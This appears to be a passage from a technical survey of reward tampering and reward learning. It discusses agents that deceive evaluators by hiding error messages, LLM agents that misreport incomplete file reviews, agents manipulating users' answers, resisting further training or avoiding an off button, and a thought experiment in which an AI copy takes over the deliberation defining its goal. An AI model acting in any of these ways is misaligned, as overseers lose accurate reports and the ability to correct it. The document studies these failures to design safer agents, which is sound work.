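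Everitt and colleagues argue that belief-based rewards can solve the problem on their board. The agent starts with a clear view and can restore it by trying to add a fifth fake. To predict what it would then see, its model must track the real diamond. Adding four fakes therefore changes neither its estimate of the diamonds in the goal area nor its reward. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) makes the general point that a reward model with access to exact beliefs can distinguish histories that look identical in the current observation. It also warns that errors in estimated beliefs may grow over time.

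The reward function must interpret these beliefs correctly. One model might store 90 percent confidence that the diamond is in the goal area as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). If further training switches the agent from the first format to the second, an unchanged reward function will encourage the opposite behaviour. The agent's goal can therefore change even though its reward function and the world stay the same, so the difference between TI-aware and TI-unaware agents matters again. According to Claim 8, a TI-aware agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its model, which could lead it to resist further training, while a TI-unaware agent has no instrumental goal to influence its model (Claim 9). Both claims assume that the reward function stays fixed and that nothing else in the world responds directly to the model.

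Even then, the reward function must correctly infer from the agent's beliefs whether the task is complete. Otherwise the agent can game it by entering belief states that the function misclassifies. The observations must also reveal the truth at least some of the time, because beliefs cannot contain more information than the history they summarize. If the fakes were permanent and always hid the goal area, a model could learn to predict the pictures without tracking the real diamond. A designer can help by rewarding the agent only when completion is clear, which gives it an incentive to produce evidence of completion.

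### An easy and a hard delusion box

In the comments on Demski's 2017 write-up, a reader asked how to classify the delusion box, since observation-utility agents and approval-directed agents both leave it unsolved. Demski agreed that it did not quite match either the easy or the hard problem of wireheading, and split it into its own easy and hard versions.

In the easy version, the agent's model represents the box as a delusion, so the agent sees no benefit in entering it and gets no reward if it enters by accident, provided it knows it has entered. In the hard version, the model is imperfect, as any real model will be, and the agent may mistake a box for the world. Demski left open how to guarantee that an agent avoids these "generalized delusion boxes".

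Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, had already accepted that the approach needs an accurate model, but argued that agents without one will fail in much simpler ways. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair. This is a good answer for errors with immediate consequences, but an agent that can tell pistols from hair dryers could still believe a false report that its task was complete, and its later experience might never correct the mistake.

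### A person with a partial view

A human evaluator also judges from limited information. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes work in which people compared short video clips of an agent's behaviour. A robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The researchers addressed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. An agent often has its own information about its work, so it can mislead an evaluator without losing any of that information.

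Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what such feedback encourages. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of behaviours and a program fits a reward function to their choices. In their model, the evaluator sees part of each behaviour, forms a belief about the rest, and tends to prefer the behaviour with the higher expected value under that belief. Let J be the true expected value of a policy and J_obs its expected value as it appears to the evaluator. If the program ignores the evaluator's limited view, RLHF trains the agent to maximize J_obs. The two quantities are related by

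J_obs = J + average overestimate − average underestimate

Suppose the policy with the highest J_obs is not truly optimal. Its true value is lower than that of a truly optimal policy with a lower J_obs, so the last two terms must account for its higher J_obs. Either the evaluator overestimates it more, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or the agent gives up real value so that the evaluator underestimates it less, which they call overjustification. They prove in Theorem 4.5 that at least one of these must occur if the same events always produce the same observations.

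In one example, an agent installs software and the evaluator reads only the log. The agent can add an instruction that hides error messages. If the log shows no errors, the evaluator cannot tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure. Suppose the evaluator values a skipped installation at 0, a visible failure at −5 and a hidden failure at −7, and thinks a log without errors is equally likely to mean a skipped installation or a hidden failure. That log then scores −3.5, higher than the −5 for a visible failure, so training favours hiding errors. This would remain true until the evaluator put the probability of a hidden failure above 5/7, or about 71 percent.

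Greater suspicion can also cause a problem called overjustification. In another example, a successful installation normally produces no log output. If the evaluator suspects that an empty log means the agent skipped the work, the agent learns to produce a long, detailed log that the evaluator would rather not read.

Lang and colleagues assume that the evaluator's observations depend on the state of the world, and not directly on the agent's actions. But many agents write the report by which people judge their work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve language models file-review tasks and compared their final reports with records of what they had read. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. Agents still missed at least one file in 67.9 percent of runs, and in 80.4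 percent of those runs the agent either claimed a complete review or failed to disclose the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had covered every file. The researchers did not examine what caused the misreporting, so their results are not direct evidence for Lang and colleagues' explanation, but they show how unreliable an evaluator's view can be when it comes from the agent's own report. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, apply the earlier analysis to language-model agents and propose training a monitor that reads the full record of the agents' work.

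### Correcting for what the evaluator believes

A learning program could also account for the evaluator's limited view. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) uses the robot hand as an example. If a rater approves of a clip because the hand seems to be grasping the object, the program should treat this as approval of grasping, even though the hand was only in front of the object.

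Even a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs may not be enough to determine what the evaluator wants. In the software example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent used the instruction that hides errors, so the evaluator's choices reveal only an average value for the two cases. A program could give a very high value to success with the instruction and a very low value to success without it, and still predict every choice correctly. An agent trained on those values would use the instruction to hide its errors.

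Lang and colleagues tested the correction with a simulated evaluator in four settings. Ordinary RLHF failed to find the optimal policy in all four, while the version that modelled the evaluator's view found it in three. They attribute that version's one failure to this remaining ambiguity and say that one of its successes was due to luck.

According to Lang and Forré, the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs about the available observations vary enough to separate the value of every combination of features that can occur. They describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether the hand grasped the object, because people do not form beliefs about every detail of what happened. Since nobody has a complete list of the features a person uses, they suggest building a substitute from the internal representations of large AI models, but leave testing this to future work.

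Another option is to let the evaluator ask the agent about things the evaluator cannot see. As with belief-based rewards, this requires translating the agent's internal beliefs into terms a person can understand. In 2024, Lang and colleagues described that problem as unsolved.

Forbidding an agent to restrict the evaluator's view would also have drawbacks. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) found that an assistant that shares a person's goals may still have good reasons to withhold information. It might do so to signal a more important fact that only it knows, or to spare an error-prone person a confusing decision. It might also do so to learn the person's preferences from their choices, though this reason no longer applies if the person can state them. An overseer who catches an agent hiding something therefore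 cannot conclude from that alone that the agent's goals differ from the user's.

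## Agents that learn the goal from a user they could influence

An agent that does not know what its user wants can ask, but the answer may depend on how it asks. In an example from the 2019 version of the paper by Everitt and colleagues, a robot finds rocks easier to collect than diamonds. It tells its user that people who ask for rocks will enjoy great luxury in the afterlife, then asks which the user wants. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) lists other ways to influence the answer. An agent could choose whom to ask, wait until that person is tired, or use words that the person understands differently. In extreme cases, it could bribe or threaten someone, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answers.

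An agent benefits from controlling the user's answers if its goal is whatever the user says. If it instead treats those answers as evidence about a goal that is already fixed, it has no reason to control them, because it can't learn anything about that goal from an answer it controlled.

### Rocks or diamonds

Suppose rocks are worth 10 if the user wants rocks, diamonds are worth 4 if the user wants diamonds, and the wrong object is worth 0. The agent can gather only one kind of object and thinks the user is equally likely to want either. Gathering rocks without asking is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 on average. If the agent asks neutrally and the user answers truthfully, it always gathers the right object, which is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 on average. The agent could also persuade the user to say "rocks" whatever the user wants.

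| Plan | Value to a learner that takes the answer at face value | Value to a learner that discounts its own influence |
|---|---|---|
| Gather rocks without asking | 5 | 5 |
| Ask neutrally | 7 | 7 |
| Persuade the user to say "rocks" | 10 | 5 |

After persuading the user, the face-value learner is certain that rocks are worth 10. The discounting learner takes into account that it would have heard "rocks" whichever wish the user had, so it still considers the two wishes equally likely. Persuasion is therefore worth no more to it than not asking.

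The same holds for a leading question that works only some of the time. If it makes a fraction q of the users who want diamonds say "rocks", the face-value learner expects 7 + 3q and the discounting learner expects 7 − 2q. Users who get the object they name receive 7 − 2q on average, so the discounting learner's estimate is accurate.

A TI-unaware agent, which plans as if its present goal will never change, has no reason to persuade the user either, but it also has no reason to ask what the user wants. In the forum post *Value learners & wireheading*, a drone is delivering a sandwich to someone who is either at home or at work, and it could find out which with a little effort. If it scores that plan by its present goal, which weights the two destinations equally, both look equally good and finding out looks like a waste. Similarly, the TI-unaware agent scores rocks at 5 and diamonds at 2,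 and collects rocks without asking. An agent sees value in asking only if it scores the outcome by what it will believe after hearing the answer. Scoring outcomes that way also gives the face-value learner a reason to persuade the user, so the difficulty is to remove that reason while keeping the reason to ask.

### Forbidding actions that shift the expected belief

Armstrong's 2015 paper illustrates the problem with a thought experiment called "Cake or Death", after an Eddie Izzard sketch. An agent can either bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it gives equal probability to cake and death being the right thing to produce. It has worked out that its programmers will say "cake" if it asks. If it asks, it will bake one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it stays undecided, and causing three deaths has an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it doesn't ask. Although the agent can already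 predict the answer, its learning rule changes the goal only once it hears it.

Armstrong proposes a condition called conservation of expected ethics, which says that no action may change the agent's expected probability that a given utility function is the right one. The condition is modeled on Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, under which an agent cannot expect an observation to move its beliefs in a particular direction. A neutral question about whether the user wants rocks or diamonds satisfies the condition. The answer will move the probability that the user wants rocks to either 0 or 1, but the expected value is still one half. Persuasion breaks the condition because the face-value learner knows beforehand that the probability will go to 1.

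However, this condition can hold on average and still leave the agent with a reason to avoid information. Suppose the agent can make three of one item but only one of the other, and will learn which is the easy one before it acts. It expects to make three of the easy item, worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A reliable source then offers to tell it that "the right item is the hard one". If the agent heard this, it would make one item, worth 1, so it avoids the source. Yet the statement is symmetric between cake and death, so the expected probability of each remains one half. Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any fact, such as that cakes are easy to make.

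Everitt and Hutter (2016) turned the idea into an agent design in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. A value reinforcement learning agent uses its reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function. It has two probability distributions over rewards, B and C. B gives the probability that the agent will observe each reward in a given state, including the effects of any tampering with its sensor. C gives the probability of each reward if the sensor were working, based on the agent's beliefs about the true utility function. The agent may take an action only if B and C assign the same probability to every reward in every state the action could lead to.

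When the evidence is the user's answer, this rule forbids persuading the user but allows a neutral question. After persuasion, the probability that the user answers "rocks" is 1 under B and one half under C, so the rule forbids it. After a neutral question, the probability is one half under both.

In Everitt and Hutter's example, a chess agent believes with probability 2/3 that losing is worth −1 and with probability 1/3 that losing is worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 either way. Without the rule, the agent loses on purpose and sets its sensor to report 1. Only the utility function that values losing at 1 can explain a reward of 1 in a lost position, so the agent becomes certain that losing is good and gives the plan a value of 1. With the rule, losing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position. Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent without the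 rule values every action the same as a standard RL agent does, because it always ends up with a utility function that fits the reward it received.

Their main theorem is that a permitted action's value depends on the states it leads to and the agent's existing beliefs about utility, not on the reward the agent will observe. They also ran a small simulation with 20 states and ten candidate utility functions. The standard RL agent always chose a state in which a faulty sensor reported the maximum reward of 3. Under most settings, the rule permitted the constrained agent to choose only states with a working sensor.

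The method's main attraction is that the designer does not have to list the actions that count as tampering, but the designer must still supply a C that matches B wherever the sensor works. In the simulation, two states known to be free of tampering were enough to work out C, but Everitt and Hutter leave open how to do this for large or infinite sets of utility functions. The theorem also covers only a single action followed by a single reward, so it does not yet apply to an agent that asks first and gathers afterwards. Finally, the rule compares probabilities without checking the sensor itself. In the neutral chess position, where both utility functions give 0, an agent with its sensor stuck at 0 would pass, although it would gain nothing by breaking the sensor.

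### Learning the intended goal directly

A designer can also leave the agent's actions unrestricted and build the discounting into the way it learns. Everitt and colleagues call this direct learning. Let Θ* stand for the parameters of the intended reward function, which the agent never observes. The agent tries to maximize the reward that Θ* assigns to the states it brings about, and it uses feedback D only to estimate Θ*. By Bayes' rule,

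P(Θ* | D, S) is proportional to P(D | Θ*, S) × P(Θ*)

where S is the situation in which the user gave the feedback. The term P(D | Θ*, S), called the likelihood, states how probable the feedback is for each wish the user might have. If the agent has persuaded the user to say "rocks", the likelihood of that answer is 1 for both wishes, so the agent's belief stays where it was.

In the causal influence diagram, an arrow runs to the rewards from Θ*, but not from the feedback or the implemented reward function. Feedback can affect the reward only by informing the agent's later actions. Under adapted versions of the assumptions behind Claim 3, a direct learner's only instrumental goal in influencing the implemented reward function is therefore to make it more informative about the intended one (Claim 4).

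On the rocks-and-diamonds board, a direct learner with a correct likelihood treats a parameter as evidence of the user's wishes only if the user set it, not if the agent toggled it itself. Unlike the TI-unaware agent, it therefore has a reason to visit the user before it gathers the diamond. On the 2019 board with an expert and a fool, the direct learner learns nothing from the fool's indiscriminate approval. Because it expects to learn more about its goal later, it also has a reason to keep the user able to give feedback and to be cautious about starting something it cannot stop, such as the diamond factory.

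The best-known version of direct learning is the game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), where a human and a robot both receive the reward that the human's preferences assign. Only the human knows these preferences, which stay fixed throughout, and the robot learns about them from what the human does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that at least one optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about the preferences.

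One of their examples shows how much depends on reading the human correctly. A person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Making two staples yields the most at first, 1.02, but a robot that infers a clear preference for staples will then make 90 of them, worth 45.9. Making one of each yields only 1.00, but a robot that correctly infers near-indifference will then make 50 of each, worth 50. The person therefore does better by giving up 0.02 at first to teach the robot. A robot that assumed people always act as if nobody were watching would misinterpret that choice.

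### Asking what the user would have said

Another way to protect the goal is to tie it to feedback that the agent had no chance to influence. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with an envelope in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. If an agent is told to maximize the reward function that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it can only try to find out what was written. If the instruction refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the contents itself. The instruction becomes safe again if it refers to what somebody would have written in an hour's time if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own note in the envelope, but it learns nothing from that note about what would otherwise have been there.

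Everitt and colleagues build this into a counterfactual reward function. The designer first picks a safe policy, for example one trained in an isolated simulation only to modest competence. To evaluate a plan, the agent predicts the states and feedback that the plan will produce. It uses all of this information to infer what feedback the user would have given if the safe policy had been acting instead. An ordinary reward-learning program turns that hypothetical feedback into a reward function, which the agent uses to score the states its real plan leads to. The program does not need to correct the hypothetical feedback for manipulation, because the safe policy does not manipulate anyone.

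If the safe policy is to ask neutrally about rocks and diamonds, persuading the user is again worth 5, because the persuaded user's answer of "rocks" does not reveal how the user would have answered a neutral question. Under Claim 5, which mirrors Claim 4, the agent's only instrumental goal in influencing the implemented reward function is to learn more about the counterfactual one. On the board with the user tile, a safe policy that walks to the user leads to the correct parameters, so the agent gathers the diamond. On the 2019 board, the safe policy stays in the left half, where it can reach the expert but not the fool.

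The 2019 version also gives a numerical example. An expert has told the agent that the user wants diamonds, and the agent has two actions left. Each search for a diamond succeeds a quarter of the time, so searching twice is worth 0.5. The agent could instead consult a fool who always says "rocks" and then pick up a rock, which never fails. A standard RL agent values this plan at 1, so it visits the fool. A counterfactual agent whose safe policy avoids the fool values the plan at 0, because it still judges the result by the expert's answer. A direct learner that trusts the expert also values it at 0.

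Direct and counterfactual learners can still pursue different goals. If the user would have given a mistaken answer to a neutral question, a direct learner tries to correct for the mistake, while a counterfactual learner acts on the mistaken answer. The counterfactual learner is easier to design because its reward-learning program never has to interpret feedback that an agent has corrupted. But it needs a model good enough to predict events that never happened, and a policy that the designer knows to be safe.

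### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong and colleagues give definitions that apply to any rule for learning a reward function. A learning process is riggable if the agent's choice of policy can change the average reward function it expects to learn. It is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment determine the reward function, so that the agent can only discover it. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable.

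Their main example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the first answer as a goal. The banking goal yields a reward of 10 and the medical goal a reward of 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing which parent to ask, so the process is riggable. If the child knows that the parents agree but doesn't know which career they favor, asking either parent gives the same answer, so the process is uninfluenceable. If the four combinations of answers are equally likely, the process is unriggable, because each parent is equally likely to give either answer. It is still influenceable, because whenever the parents disagree, the choice of parent decides the goal.

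Armstrong and colleagues turned this into a small gridworld in which each move reduces the reward by 0.1 and the father is closer than the mother. They trained one agent on the ordinary rule and another on a counterfactual version whose safe policy was to ask the mother. They counted the mother's answer as correct.

| What the agent believes about the answers | What the ordinary agent does | Its reward by its own reckoning | Its reward by the mother's answer | The counterfactual agent's reward |
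|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, answer unknown | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the ordinary agent walks over to hear an answer it can already predict because, under its rule, the answer doesn't count until it has asked. In the second, the same rule leads it to avoid asking. The setup favours the counterfactual agent because both agents' scores depend on the answer it was built to follow. The experiment is better evidence of how a riggable agent behaves than of how well a counterfactual one would serve a real user.

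A riggable agent may even choose a plan that is worse by every goal it might adopt. If asking the mother loses the agent one extra point, the agent that expects "banker" from her and "doctor" from the father still asks her, because its reward is then 9 instead of 1. Yet the lost point lowers its reward under either goal. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process produces this kind of waste after some relabelling of its possible reward functions, and that an unriggable process never does.

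A learning rule can sound sensible and still be riggable. The post *learning and manipulating learning*, which introduces the paper, describes an AI facing two guards, one truthful and one a liar. Once the AI is 99 percent sure which guard is truthful, it must accept that guard's answer about what humans prefer. If it is 98 percent sure and expects an answer that would be hard to act on, it does best to stop investigating. A powerful AI could instead take control of the guard first and force a different answer.

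An agent can still manipulate an unriggable learning process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess agent plays white or black, and its reward function favours the side it plays. Before the toss, the agent can press a switch that makes the reward function favour the other side. The chance that white's victory earns the reward is one half whether or not the agent presses the switch, so the process is unriggable. But the agent presses it, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Pressing the switch changes the goal for each outcome of the toss but leaves the average the same, as with the source that says "the right item is the hard one".

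Armstrong (2020), in *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*, shows that these definitions fit the diagrams of Everitt and colleagues. The agent's observations split into states, which earn reward, and data, which provide information about the reward function. The user's true reward function becomes part of the unknown environment. In a comment, Ryan Carey suggested that uninfluenceability resembles data having no effect on the reward function in any individual case, and unriggability resembles data having no effect on average. Direct learning and counterfactual reward functions are both uninfluenceable in this sense.

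An agent with an uninfluenceable learning process is learning about fixed facts in the formal sense, but it can still learn the wrong thing from them. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly with a larger set of imaginable environments, that leads to the same optimal behaviour. The construction uses odd blends of goals. For the child with four equally likely combinations, the "fact" that both parents say "banker" would point to 1.5 times the banker's reward function minus 0.5 times the doctor's.

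### What the designer has to know about the user

Direct learning gives the agent good incentives only if the likelihood is right. The agent never observes the intended reward function, so it cannot learn the likelihood from data, and the designer must supply it. Everitt and colleagues point out that the likelihood has to describe every way the agent might have affected the feedback. If the designer gives the expert and the fool equal credibility, the agent may consult both and average their answers.

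Researchers commonly assume that people are nearly rational and choose each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. If a user who wants diamonds gets 4 for saying "diamonds" and 0 for saying "rocks", the user says "rocks" with probability 1/(1 + e⁴), or about 1.8 percent. A learner that starts at 50 percent and hears "rocks" becomes about 98 percent sure that the user wants rocks. But this model treats mistakes as random, and those caused by manipulation are not. If the user said "rocks" because of a story about the afterlife, the probability should still be 50 percent.

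Such a learner may have no incentive to manipulate the user. Its model assumes that a story about the afterlife won't change the user's answer, so it may tell the story or not, whichever is quicker, and then believe the answer. The agent does have this incentive if it predicts answers with a separate model that improves with experience. It would then expect persuasion to work every time but still treat the answer as sincere, so it would value the plan at about 9.8. Everitt and Hutter's rule is meant to catch this mismatch between how an agent predicts answers and how it interprets them.

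In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found a way to solve the game between human and robot that takes exponentially less computation and does not require the human to be rational. That lets a designer use a more realistic model of the human, but somebody still has to specify how a manipulated person talks. Everitt and colleagues suggest keeping the likelihood open to correction and making the agent TI-unaware about it, so that the agent has no reason to resist when the designer fixes a mistake.

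Under Claims 4 and 5, the agent also keeps its incentive to gain information. This is usually good, because it makes the agent ask the user questions. But suppose the user's casual answers are right only 80 percent of the time, so that asking casually is worth 5.6 and an interrogation that forces out the truth is worth 7. The agent would then give up to 1.4 in other value to interrogate the user, and neither claim counts the user's distress against doing so. Only the intended reward function can do that, and the agent may not yet know enough about it to refrain from interrogating the user.

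These designs also don't solve the "read the user's rating" problem. A reader of *learning and manipulating learning* imagined an agent whose learning process is unriggable and whose reward function counts its teacher's smiles. That agent would still have a strong reason to give the teacher a drug that causes smiling.

An agent can also fail in the opposite way, by ignoring people who are trying to correct it. A direct learner that wrongly assumes annoyed users are unreliable will give little weight to an annoyed user telling it to stop. A counterfactual learner can ignore a correction even when it has no mistaken beliefs. Suppose its safe policy is to ask one neutral question on the first morning, and the user would have answered "rocks". The agent brings rocks, and the user sees them scratch the floor and sincerely asks for diamonds instead. This request does not change what the user would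 have said that morning, so the agent keeps bringing rocks.

Armstrong and colleagues accept a version of this trade-off. They write that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so a designer who wants an unriggable one must decide many details in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". They leave open whether a compromise could be almost unriggable and still easy to correct.

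## An agent that can influence the definition of its own goal

A designer worried that an agent will manipulate real people could base the agent's goal on imaginary people instead. Demski's 2017 write-up describes an AI that tries to do whatever an idealized human society, deliberating under ideal conditions, would decide is best. Researchers call this goal coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). The society exists only as a description, so the AI cannot flatter or drug its members, but Demski argues that the AI might still corrupt their decision.

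### A copy inside the deliberation

The AI can't simulate a whole society, so it has to reason about what the society would decide. Its members might work out that they are part of a thought experiment meant to guide decisions about the real world. To understand that world better, they might simulate it, and the simulation would contain an exact copy of the AI. Demski supposes, for the sake of argument, that the copy could break out of the simulation and control what the society decides.

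The AI and its copy run the same program, so they make the same choices. If the AI adopts the rule "break out of any simulation I am in and take over", the copy adopts it too. The copy can then make the society decide that the best possible thing is something trivial, such as a disk full of zeros. The AI in the real world can then fully achieve its goal by filling a disk with zeros.

Suppose the society would ask for cures for diseases if left alone, and the AI expects to achieve 60 percent of what the society asks for, which is worth 0.6. A disk of zeros is worth 1 if the society asks for it and 0 otherwise. Let p be the probability, before the AI chooses, that the society asks for zeros.

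| Plan | Value if the AI counts what its choice implies about the copy | Value if the AI holds p fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Work on cures | 0.6 | 0.6 × (1 − p) |
| Adopt the takeover rule and fill a disk with zeros | 1 | p |

An observation-utility agent can have this problem even though nobody rewrites its utility function, which is always "whatever the ideal society would decide". The agent has to estimate what that society would decide, and the estimate depends on what the agent assumes about its own choice.

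The AI is logically uncertain, meaning it does not know what follows from facts it already has. Someone can know the rule for calculating pi without knowing its trillionth digit. Similarly, a complete description of the society would determine the society's decision, but the AI lacks the computing power to work it out. Demski notes that a real person's judgement might also be hard to compute, even for an AI that knew all of that person's preferences.

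The society's decision is a fixed logical fact, like a digit of pi, but the AI's own choice is one of the steps in calculating it. This gives the AI what Demski calls logical control over its utility function. A designer could stipulate that the society never discovers that it is imaginary, or never builds copies of the AI, but Demski prefers a design whose safety does not depend on assumptions about what people will do.

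### Ignoring the influence

Demski suggests that the AI should ignore any influence its actions have on its estimate of its utility function, and act as if it could affect only the real world. In the table's last column, an AI that does this works on cures whenever p is below 0.375. Adopting the takeover rule does not raise p, so the AI gains nothing from it. The copy reasons the same way, so the AI has little reason to expect a takeover. However, Demski's suggestion does not repair a goal that something else has corrupted. If the AI had other grounds for putting p above 0.375, it would still fill the disk.

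The suggestion resembles Armstrong's indifference methods, which adjust an agent's reward so that it has no motive to influence a particular event. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot that hands out "18 and over" wristbands at a concert and later serves drinks. Half of the visitors are adults, and the robot can judge this correctly by sight two thirds of the time. Asking to see ID lowers its reward by 1. Humans check 1 percent of visitors and correct any wristband mistakes they find, and the robot loses 1 for each correction. At the bar, it earns 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without. Judging visitors by sight earns the robot about 0.50 per visitor, but giving everyone a wristband earns 0.99, so it does that and serves alcohol to teenagers.

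One remedy is to score only drinks served to visitors whose ID a human has checked, with a reward of 1 for serving an adult and a loss of 1 for serving a minor. The robot usually doesn't know whom the humans checked, so it has to assume they may have checked any visitor. Giving out extra wristbands no longer increases its reward, because the reward depends on the visitor's age. The robot now gives wristbands and drinks only to visitors it believes are adults.

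Armstrong and O'Rourke also consider a counterfactual reward function, based on who would have a wristband if the robot had always asked for ID. This works too, but they note that it is unsuitable when people need to control the agent through actual events.

An agent that is indifferent to an event can behave the same way as one that ignores the event. An agent that thinks a coin can't land heads will bet on tails at any odds. So will an agent that receives the same reward for heads whatever it bets, because its bet then matters only if the coin lands tails. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove this equivalence for events that the agent cannot influence. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes the connection for agents that act as if nobody will ever switch them off or modify them.

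*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines an adjustment that gives an agent, on shutdown, the reward it would otherwise have expected from that point on. The agent becomes indifferent to the shutdown itself, but it may still take a route that avoids the off button or build other agents that lack the button.

### Causes and evidence

Demski also compares the suggestion to causal decision theory (CDT), which ranks options by the consequences they would cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* contrasts causal dependence with merely evidential dependence. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks options by how good the outcome is likely to be given that the agent chooses them, so it also counts what a choice indicates about things it does not cause. In the thought experiment, EDT treats adopting the takeover rule as evidence that the copy has done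 the same. CDT holds the society's decision fixed, because nothing the AI does in the real world causes it.

In an earlier post, *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Demski had looked for a case where this difference matters. Half of a population of robots, the smoke-lovers, gain 10 from smoking, and the other half lose 1. A robot can't observe which kind it is, but its taste still affects what it chooses. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers and destroys them all, whether or not they smoke, and each loses 100. Smoking therefore always leaves a smoke-lover 10 better off, and CDT recommends it.

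Under EDT, smoking is bad news because it suggests that the robot is on the list. Suppose robots occasionally smoke by accident after deciding not to. EDT smoke-lovers then end up smoking 1.5 times as often as the others. At that rate, smoking raises a robot's probability of being a smoke-lover from 50 to 60 percent, and the extra expected loss of 10 cancels the pleasure of 10.

Demski admitted that a robot that cannot observe its own goal is badly designed. The idealized society seemed a better example, because even a well-designed AI could be unsure what that society would decide.

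One reader responded to the smoking post with a case where CDT seems to do worse. In this case, a smoke-lover that smokes gains 10 if the hunter kills it but loses 90 if it survives and falls ill. The robots don't otherwise mind dying. If those outcomes are equally likely, a CDT robot values smoking at −40 and abstains. An EDT robot reasons that only a smoke-lover would choose to smoke and infers that the hunter is coming, so it smokes and gains 10. Another reader defended CDT's choice, arguing that the robot could do better only with information it doesn't have. Demski wanted an agent that learns about its goal from its choices without trying to control its goal through them. Demski proposed a formula for this but, after a reader found a mistake, conceded that it achieved less than expected.

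CDT is also hard to apply to a copy because the agent has to imagine its program choosing one thing in the real world and another in the simulation, although the same program cannot do both. Demski and Garrabrant describe how to reason about such logically impossible situations as an open problem. Ignoring copies can also lead to worse results in other settings. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each gain by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. CDT recommends betrayal even against an exact copy, so both players do worse than they could have. A designer might therefore want the AI to take account of copies it meets in the world but not of a copy inside the definition of its goal.

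### Beliefs fit the world, and the world fits goals

Demski uses the philosophical idea of direction of fit to explain why the AI should ignore this influence. In *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, Konek and Levinstein illustrate the idea with Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and the man buys margarine, he should change what is in the basket. If the detective's record says he bought butter, the detective should change the record. A goal is like the list because the world should come to fit it, while a belief is like the record because it should fit the world.

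The AI cannot directly observe its goal, which is set by human deliberation. It should form accurate beliefs about that goal and then act to achieve it. An AI that takes over the deliberation is instead changing the goal to whatever is easiest to achieve.

Konek and Levinstein use the distinction to answer a puzzle about beliefs that influence the world. Emily sees a child playing in front of her, while ten more children wait in a summerhouse and read her mind. If she is certain that the first child is there, each of the ten comes out with probability one half. If she is certain that the child is not there, all ten come out. If she believes what she sees, her expected total squared error is at least 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. Denying it gives her an error of 1 about the first child but lets her predict the other ten perfectly. Konek and Levinstein accept that denial is the better action if accuracy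 is all she wants. They still consider the denial irrational, because a belief should be judged by how well it fits the world rather than by what it causes.

Demski thought this picture was a little too clean and probably badly wrong in some respect. CDT, indifference and an agent's willingness to accept correction might, in Demski's view, turn out to be less closely related than they seem. Demski also took Armstrong's work as a sign that the problem is difficult, because nobody has found a single change that makes such adjustments unnecessary.

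### When the person is real and present

CDT protects the idealized society because the AI cannot cause that society's decision, but it does not protect a real user in the same way, because an assistant can influence the user's rating. If flattery raises the rating from 6 to 9, CDT counts that effect. To extend Demski's suggestion to the user, a designer has to make the assistant ignore an effect it really does cause.

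Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a way to do this. They call a part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm deliberately. Their agent ignores any effect its actions have on reward through the delicate part. When it scores a plan, it assumes that the delicate part will develop as it would under some default action. If the default is to hand in a neutral report, the agent assumes the user will hold the opinion they would have after reading that report, so the flattering report scores 3 and the honest one 6.

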